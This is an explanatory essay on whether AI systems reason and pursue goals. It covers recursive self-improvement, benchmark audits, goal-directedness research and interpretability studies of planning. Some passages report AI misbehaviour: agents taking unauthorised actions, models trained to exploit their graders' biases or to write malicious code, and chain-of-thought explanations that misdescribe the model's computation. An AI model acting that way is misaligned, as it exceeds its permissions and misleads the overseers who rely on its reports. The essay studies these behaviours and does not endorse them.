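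In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck. However, METR was not confident that there were no bottlenecks, and it changed its view of them several times during the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. That threshold is meant to give notice before AI transforms research, so crossing it would not mean that the models could do the research alone.

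Whether self-improvement speeds up is in any case a separate question from whether the system reasons. Suppose that the first improvement adds $g$ to a system's ability, and that each improvement makes the next one $r$ times as large. If $r$ is less than 1, the total gain is

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

With a first gain of 10 points and $r = 0.5$, the system's total gain would level off at 20 points. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total keeps growing without limit. But $r$ depends on both the solver and the difficulty of the remaining problems. A simple search could have a high $r$ for quite some time in a field full of easy gains, and a brilliant researcher could have a low $r$ in a field with few gains left.

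### Coding scores and rejected research

Claims about self-improvement often rely on coding benchmarks, which can overstate or understate a system's ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues had used. People had already filtered this version to remove impossible problems. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who repaired every problem correctly could score as low as 84%.

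OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. In June, four months after the audit, Anthropic still cited the rise in SWE-bench scores from low single digits to near the maximum as a sign of rapid progress. Much of that progress was surely real, but contamination may have exaggerated it.

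The audit casts less doubt on the Darwin Gödel Machine's results. Its first and best agents used the same language model, with the same training data, so memorisation alone can't explain why the best agent scored 30 points higher. A better harness might have made it easier to use memorised answers, though, and the gains on Polyglot are useful evidence partly because that benchmark is less well known.

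Writing code that passes tests is also only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers meant for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected their results on both questions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

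The experiment distinguishes two abilities that the figures for AI-written code do not. The agents could build whatever the research needed, but they could not turn it into a result that experts accepted. But there were only two cases, and the judges had already spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Human research often fails too. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so two ordinary papers would both be rejected about 56% of the time. The rejections are reasonable evidence that these agents were not reliable researchers in mid-2026, but weak evidence that they couldn't reason.

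### A successor designed without people

Only the strongest meaning, in which a system designs its successor without people, matches what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind. No system has done this. In November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, proposed legal speed limits to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). According to Portfolio.hu, he defines this as a process in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He said that models can't do this yet but could become able to in the near future (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

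His company would lose from tight limits on AI development but gain from a reputation for building systems powerful enough to need them, which is a reason to be cautious about his forecast. His statement that the ability does not exist yet is easier to believe because it agrees with METR's findings.

In the same week, Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the Gemini models' recent gains to advances in recursive self-improvement. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping to develop future ones under human oversight. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reports that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. Kavukcuoglu's claim doesn't contradict Amodei's, because Amodei was talking about models that need no people to build better ones.

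Salvaggio questions what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. When Claude writes code for training the next Claude, the old model does not change. The company's range of models improves, through the work of old models and engineers using a great deal of hardware. Before treating the result as evidence about the old model, a tester has to work out how much that model contributed.

Even if a system designed a better successor without human help, that would not necessarily show general reasoning. Models usually improve when developers train them with more computing power and more text, so a short script could produce a better successor by renting twice as many computers and running last year's training program unchanged. A useful test would give the system the same resources its predecessor's designers had, so that any improvement had to come from a better design.

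Narrow search with an automatic checker is harder to rule out. It works very well when checking takes little time or compute. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. An automatic evaluator scored each design, and no person intervened between rounds. Some circuits were at least ten times better than published ones.

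Checking a new language model properly takes far longer, because someone has to train it first. If a full training run takes three months, trying 80 designs one after another, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its agents, would take 20 years. Suppose a designer faces 20 yes-or-no choices, which give $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible designs, and can do only ten full runs. Ten random guesses would have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the best design. A system that found an excellent design under these conditions would need some way of predicting which ideas would work.

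However, small experiments can supply many of those predictions. Developers routinely train small models and measure how well they predict text, using a metric called perplexity, because the results often carry over to large models. Portfolio.hu reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed perplexity as part of a common measure of AI ability, calling it the closest thing to a model's IQ. A search program could test thousands of small designs and select the one that predicted text best for full training. If better prediction also made the large model better at reasoning, the program would have designed a more general successor while being no more general than AlphaGo Zero.

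The result would be much closer to a sufficient sign of general reasoning if nobody had told the system what to measure. The system would have to notice a weakness in current models, such as their poor memory for past conversations, invent a way to measure it, find a remedy, and check that the remedy hadn't damaged anything else. Success using only a few full training runs would be very hard to explain without general reasoning. Testers could set such a task today and record every human intervention. Failure would show little, because hardly anyone who can reason could design a language model alone. The system wouldn't need to choose the project itself, since people can reason about work that others assign them.

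## Does pursuing goals of its own show that a system reasons?

Some people would still hesitate to call a system intelligent if it only ever did assigned work. They expect an intelligent being to want things and to pursue them before anyone asks. But the claim that a system has goals can mean any of three things:

- The system behaves as if it had a goal, for instance by bringing about the same outcome whatever gets in the way.
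- It holds a goal that nobody set for it.
- It reasons from the goal to the action, choosing what to do by working out what would follow.

Only the claim that a system works out what the consequences would be is about reasoning. People often treat goal-like behaviour and self-chosen goals as evidence of reasoning because they are easier to observe.

### The thermostat and the intentional stance

Goal-like behaviour alone is almost no evidence of reasoning. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. It behaves as if it had a goal, keeping the room near 20°C even in weather its maker never considered, but it consists of little more than a temperature sensor and a switch.

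The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when attributing a goal is justified. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or from the goals and beliefs that would make sense for it. He called the third the intentional stance. It works well for a chess program. Nobody can predict the program's moves by following the electrons, but anyone who knows chess can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because that helps it win. For Dennett, the success of such predictions justifies saying that the program wants to win.

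Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a very simple case of a system with goals. But saying that it wants the room to be at 20°C adds nothing to what we can predict from its design. Attributing a goal becomes useful when a system can reach an outcome in many ways that an observer could not list beforehand.

This makes the attribution depend partly on the observer, since an engineer who could calculate every move of the chess program would not need to mention winning. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett held that the pattern is real even if someone can predict the moves without it. The engineer would miss the fact that the program would also have tried to win from other positions.

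### Do long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks that goal-like behaviour and the ability to do long tasks are nearly the same thing. He wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), posted under the name So8res, in reply to people who had noticed that language models seemed to want very little and thought this counted against earlier warnings about AI systems with goals.

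The argument starts from the surprises that long real-world tasks keep producing. Nobody can write out the whole plan beforehand, because it would need a branch for everything that might happen. If a project lasts 30 days and each day can turn out in three ways, a complete plan needs $3^{30}$ branches, or about 200 trillion. The system therefore has to replan as it goes. If it drifted towards a new target after every setback, it would rarely finish, so a system that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the system.

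Soares borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to talk about its goals. Soares adds that a system's goal need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want good meals and friends, and they invented birth control.

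Critics replied that a goal supplied by a prompt is not the system's own. If someone asks a language model how to achieve an outcome and reports each obstacle, the model will suggest ways round them. This counts as wanting the outcome under Soares's definition. But if the person asks for a different outcome, the same model will usually help with that instead. The goal persists through the prompt, which the harness can repeat at every step. Defenders can answer, correctly, that the model, prompt and harness together pursue the goal, and that this is what matters to anyone in their way. But the goal still came from outside the model.

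A model could also contribute to a long project while pursuing a much shorter-term goal. Suppose people train a model for six-month projects by rating how useful each hour of its work looks. The model might aim just for their approval, and only the raters would have the six-month goal. Companies are a little like this, in that they can pursue a plan for decades while most employees are trying to satisfy their managers. Soares's supporters can fairly reply that the employees still want something.

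Systems can now do far longer tasks than in 2023, with METR's time horizons up more than 270-fold since GPT-4, so there is some evidence about whether Soares or his critics were right. Models have evidently become much better at returning to a target after setbacks, which supports Soares, but users still supply most of the targets, which supports his critics. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions, but an agent can take unauthorised steps towards an assigned goal without having goals of its own.

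Who set a system's goal hardly matters to whether it reasons generally. A system that gets past many kinds of unfamiliar obstacle is working out what to do, even if someone else chose its goal. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a preliminary test of whether simple measures of persistence, dexterity and adaptability predict success on harder work. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark. But newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so the correlation could be high even if adaptability isn't the cause.

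### Exploring without a prompt

If a goal from a prompt doesn't count, a test can remove the prompt. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) list five components that they think a true intelligence needs. One is a set of "core directives", basic drives like those that keep an animal alive. To show that it has them, a system must keep exploring in pursuit of goals without any outside reward and derive smaller goals from its basic drives.

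Subasioglu and Subasioglu judge that leading language models fail on drives, because the models' objective is set from outside during training and they explore nothing until someone prompts them. They based this on published descriptions rather than their own tests. Soar, a rule-based AI design from the 1980s, also fails on drives, but it has three of the other components on their list, while a language model has one at most. Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept that language models can do far more than Soar. Their list describes how a system is organised, so it is a poor guide to what the system can work out.

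AI models wait for prompts partly because of how the products are built. An engineer could write a short script that prompts a model every hour to do whatever it finds worthwhile. The model would then start projects that nobody had specified, but its ability to reason would not have changed. Hunger prompts animals in much the same way, which weakens the objection that the script is just another prompt.

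Simple systems can also explore without any outside reward. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents to play video games without using the games' scores. Each agent received an internal reward whenever it failed to predict what would happen next, which drove it towards unfamiliar situations. Many agents became fairly good at the games. But when the researchers put a television with random channels in a maze, the agents learned much more slowly, because they could not learn to predict the pictures.

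These agents explored without a prompt, but they were not general reasoners. Deriving smaller goals is better evidence of reasoning, because a system that works out that it needs a key to open a door is reasoning from a goal to an action. But testers can check for this just as well by assigning the main goal themselves.

### Changing what an action does

A tester can find out whether a system acts because of the consequences by changing those consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe will block the water, but it won't grow if someone installs a wider pipe. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a new price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

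Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch to the left. If the experimenter instead keeps the cheese mostly on the right but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, the mouse should choose left to end up on the right. A mouse that only has a habit of turning right would not switch in either case.

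Psychologists use a related test to distinguish goals from habits. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Afterwards the rats pressed the lever less, even though it no longer produced pellets, so they could not have learned to press less by getting unpleasant ones. They had evidently been pressing because they expected pellets.

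The thermostat fails this kind of test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only when they include the process that created it. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different world would have produced different behaviour, but the finished system usually can't adapt because its weights no longer change. A tester who includes the creation process may therefore be crediting the system with its designers' reasoning.

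Language models also have fixed weights when people use them, but they can often adjust to a change that someone describes in the prompt or that they discover during a task. To succeed at the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, a system has to discover what the keys do. A stricter test would swap the keys' functions halfway through a game.

Passing once is still weak evidence of general reasoning. An engineer could add a rule to a thermostat that reverses the switch if the room gets colder when it should be warming. The thermostat would then cope if a cooler replaced its heater, but not if a valve jammed or a sensor broke. A pass is stronger evidence when the changes are more varied and harder to anticipate, because nobody can write a rule for each one.

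### How much better than chance

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which is how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose which decisions to study, and a possible goal that gives each outcome a value.
2. Work out how agents would behave if they pursued that goal with different degrees of competence, but were otherwise as random as possible.
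3. Find the degree of competence that best predicts the system's actual decisions.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

They measure accuracy with logarithms of probabilities. Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between two options and takes the one that serves the goal with probability $p$. Its score for each decision is

$$p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) - \ln \tfrac{1}{2}$$

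If the agent takes the goal-serving option 90% of the time, this gives

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.325 + 0.693 \approx 0.37$$

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

| How often the agent takes the goal-serving option | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

An agent that takes the goal-serving option only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because avoiding an outcome is as predictable as seeking it. Scores for independent decisions add up, so ten decisions at 90% give about 3.7 nats. A typical record of those choices is then about 40 times as probable given the goal as it would be by chance.

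That factor of 40 is a likelihood ratio that compares pursuing the goal with acting at random, rather than reasoning with not reasoning. A thermostat that always makes the right choice gets the maximum score of 0.69 per decision, so even a perfect score is no evidence of reasoning.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by accident. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid where the aim was to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, an agent that behaved perfectly scored lower, because more kinds of behaviour would have reached it.

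The score also depends on which outcomes the testers choose. Any program that always gives the same output could be said to have the goal of producing it, so it makes little sense to score a language model on the text it writes. A system pursuing a goal that no tester thought of could also score close to zero, which makes the measure least reliable for goals that nobody set.

A goal can also predict a system's behaviour very well in familiar situations and then fail in new ones. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin looked like the agent's goal, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation, as Kenton and colleagues do, may help to separate a real goal from one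 that only happened to fit the behaviour. They also see promise in looking for goals inside the network.

### How hard language models try

A system can miss its target because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

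$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

For example, suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average, and a model with certain measuring skills could build one of 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3.

The blocks existed only in text, and models typed commands to measure or stack them in four tasks. Each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height, so a single measurement of an 8 cm block would typically be off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 by about 0.2 cm.

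| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers too, despite random errors and distracting text |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights at the start |

To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers first tested each skill alone, for instance by asking for the height of a single block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each skill as well as it had alone.

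They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built poorly matched towers.

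In a further experiment, encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable trait.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stopped measuring early might then be putting that aim ahead of the assigned one. They tested only goals stated in the prompt, so the results don't show whether the models had any goals of their own. They also couldn't properly test models that reason at length, because these often made up the environment's replies. All eight models are now well behind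 the best systems.

The formula also shows why this trait is different from reasoning. A system that is very bad at measuring and planning can get the maximum score by using what little ability it has, while a system that reasons very well can get a low score if it stops too soon.

### Do models have preferences of their own?

A system that never acts unprompted might still have preferences that show up in its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving an animal. They then checked whether the choices were consistent. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. With three options, two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular, so random answers would be circular a quarter of the time. The largest models' choices were circular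 less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent preferences emerge as models get larger. Some of these preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenged this kind of evidence in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that the preferences models express can shift considerably with the wording and format of the question. They also pointed out that Mazeika and colleagues had forced GPT-4o to choose between lives in different countries. When the model could instead answer that it had no preference, much of the apparent bias disappeared.

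People's preferences shift with wording as well. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72% chose the safer programme when told that it would save 200 people, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 would die. People have goals despite this inconsistency, so a model's inconsistency doesn't prove that it has none. But it makes it risky to infer a model's values from one set of questions.

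Coherent preferences would be poor evidence of reasoning in any case. A program that always chose whichever outcome came first alphabetically would have coherent preferences, since they would never form a cycle.

### Goals without reasoning, and reasoning without goals

No person gave the digger wasp *Sphex* its goal of stocking its burrow with paralysed crickets for its young. It leaves each cricket at the entrance while it checks inside, then drags the cricket in. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a cricket a short distance away during the check, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and checked the burrow again. He kept moving the cricket, and the wasp did the same thing about forty times in a row. Wasps in another colony stopped checking after two or three rounds, so the species is less mechanical than this wasp was. Still, the wasp persists despite obstacles, and nobody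 would expect it to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

People can also reason without setting themselves goals. In 1984 the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. The patients did very little when left alone, but they could act when someone prompted them, and their intellectual abilities were normal. They would have failed a test that required unprompted exploration, even though they could reason.

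Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made a similar point about AI in *Nature* in 2026. People usually have both intelligence and autonomy, but it doesn't follow that one requires the other, and an oracle that spoke only when asked a question could still be intelligent. Laplane's patients had learned to reason while they had goals, so they don't show that a mind could learn to reason without ever having any. That limitation matters for theories about how general reasoning arises, but it matters much less for tests of a finished system, because the tester can set a goal and see whether the system works out how to reach it.

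## Can looking inside a system show reasoning or goals?

Suppose two programs answer 1,776 when asked for 37 × 48. One multiplies the numbers, while the other looks up the answer in a table of all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers. No two-digit question can distinguish them, but an engineer could by reading their code. A three-digit question would also expose the table, but only a tester who knew where the table ended would know to ask one. Nobody knows exactly what a language model's training data cover, because there are too many for anyone to read.

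The second program, like Block's lookup table, shows why some people, including the forum participant who proposed the board-game test, prefer internal evidence. But a neural network has no readable code for its decisions. As the network processes an input, each layer produces long lists of unlabelled numbers, known as its activity.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small, separate program that predicts something from a network's activity. To find out whether a chess network represents a future move, for instance, researchers record its activity on thousands of positions, train the probe on most of them, and check its predictions on the rest. A successful probe can still mislead. It might be computing the answer itself, so researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison. The network might also contain information about the future move without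 using it to choose its current move.

An intervention changes the network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes too. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match. They can also set some activity to zero or add a pattern to it. If the output changes as predicted, that is good evidence that the network was using the activity they altered.

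In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest models of three families, the probes did well using only the activity at the line break, before the second line had begun. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models planned at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B did.

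### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out lines of play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network alone, which still plays very strongly. They kept only the roughly 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, to make it less likely that the network was relying entirely on rules of thumb about what good positions look like.

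In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activity on that square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Averaged across all the puzzles, this kind of replacement was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The same change to the most influential ordinary square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

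They also found that one number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting it to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in puzzles chosen to need it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which is what people usually mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that it does, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. How it did so varied greatly between positions. Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee a good move. *The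 Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" before its final answer, and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game through rewards, without being given a planning procedure or a way to simulate the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting the consequences, and acts on the result.

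The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes a direct route appeared but was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate.

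For the intervention, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then took the long route, with the range across the network's three layers.

| Change to the plan | Patterns from the probes | Random patterns of similar size |
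|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The random patterns are an important control, because crude interference alone sent the agent the long way almost a third of the time in most cases. The real patterns did so far more often, so the agent was evidently acting on the plans. But planning is limited as a sign of general reasoning, since this agent was built and trained for one kind of puzzle. Deep Blue also planned, which its programmers knew without probes because they had written the search themselves.

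### How Claude chose a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could start a line of verse without planning the ending and choose a rhyme only at the last word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, their employer. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". They used the copy to trace which features influenced which, then tested their conclusions by intervening in the original model.

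1. They gave the model a first line ending in "grab it". It wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit".
2. They traced the features that had led to "rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the second line had begun.
3. They suppressed the "rabbit" features. The model now headed for "habit", and the words leading up to the ending changed to suit it.
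4. They suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem, trying this at each position in turn. It affected the final word only at the line break.
5. They added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

The change to the earlier words is the most informative result. A feature that only made the model more likely to write "green" at the end would not explain why the model also changed the rest of the line to lead up to it.

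Even so, the experiment demonstrates planning over only a single line of verse, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as existence proofs from a biased sample.

Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of this kind of planning in 23 open models, whereas Ma and Rui found only one that used the line break. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), altering rhyme features changed the words leading up to the rhyme in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion it changed them no more than random variation did. Whether researchers find rhyme planning therefore seems to depend on the model's size and design, and on how strictly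 they define planning.

### Two steps without writing them down

Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised the answer, Austin, or it might have first inferred that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

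They also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route. A network may therefore both compute and retrieve the same answer.

Addition also mixes calculation with memorised facts. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is around 92, separately retrieves the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and combines the two to get 95. The feature for that fact is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the model has to work out a year from a volume number. In one citation, replacing it with the feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model uses one memorised fact in several tasks that don't look like sums, which is what one would hope to find in a system that reasons.

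### The J-space

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described something that might link many such steps. They looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later on. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

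Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in that layer at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects specific to one context. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's own method of turning its final activity into words gives every word in the vocabulary its own pattern. The "J-space" consists of combinations of a small number of these patterns, typically about 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activity.

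Gurnee and colleagues defined the patterns by their connection with words, but the patterns also represented conclusions that the model never wrote. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the pattern for "spider" was active while it worked out the answer. Swapping that pattern for the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions like this, these swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

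Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" pattern contains a bit of "8", in which case swapping the animals would simply replace one answer with another. The animal swaps took effect at earlier layers than the answer swaps, so the model was using the intermediate idea before it had the answer.

The result most relevant to generality came from using the same swap in different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 53%.

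Blocking the most active patterns left the model able to classify sentiment and judge grammar, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest blocking. It also became much worse at translation and analogies. In a plain-language summary, Anthropic describes this as losing "higher-order cognitive functions", which rather overstates the result, since the model still did fairly well on school mathematics when it could write out its working.

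This is the best internal evidence so far that a language model contains something general-purpose, because many different operations use the same representations. But the questions were about familiar things like spiders and France, many of the swaps failed, and Anthropic was studying its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that outsiders can use the method but doesn't check the main results on Claude.

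### Looking for goals

The same tools could in principle find goals that behavioural tests can miss because no tester thought to check for them. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to exploit the biases of the programs that graded it, and found that the patterns for "reward" and "bias" were active. In another model, which tended to write malicious code, the patterns for "secretly" and "trick" were active.

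These words are useful clues for an auditor, but they don't establish that the models had goals. People had trained both models to misbehave, so the researchers knew roughly what to expect. The pattern for "trick" might also appear because a model recognises that some code is deceptive, even if it has no aim to deceive. An intervention can help distinguish recognising deception from aiming to deceive.

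In one experiment, Claude had to choose between A and B after being told that its last choice had made it happy or sad. Patterns for repeating the choice were active after a happy outcome, and patterns for switching were active after a sad one. Swapping these patterns reversed its decision in both cases. Claude was evidently using a strategy that it had selected based on the reported outcome. However, the prompt included an instruction to consider repeating or switching, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude had a lasting goal of its own. To show one, researchers would need to find a single representation that steers the model towards the same outcome in many situations, including some where nobody has mentioned that outcome.

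### Can we believe the chain of thought?

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its internal activity, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by the mixed method above, but its explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned how people explain addition separately from learning how to add.

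To test models that reason at length, researchers give them hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

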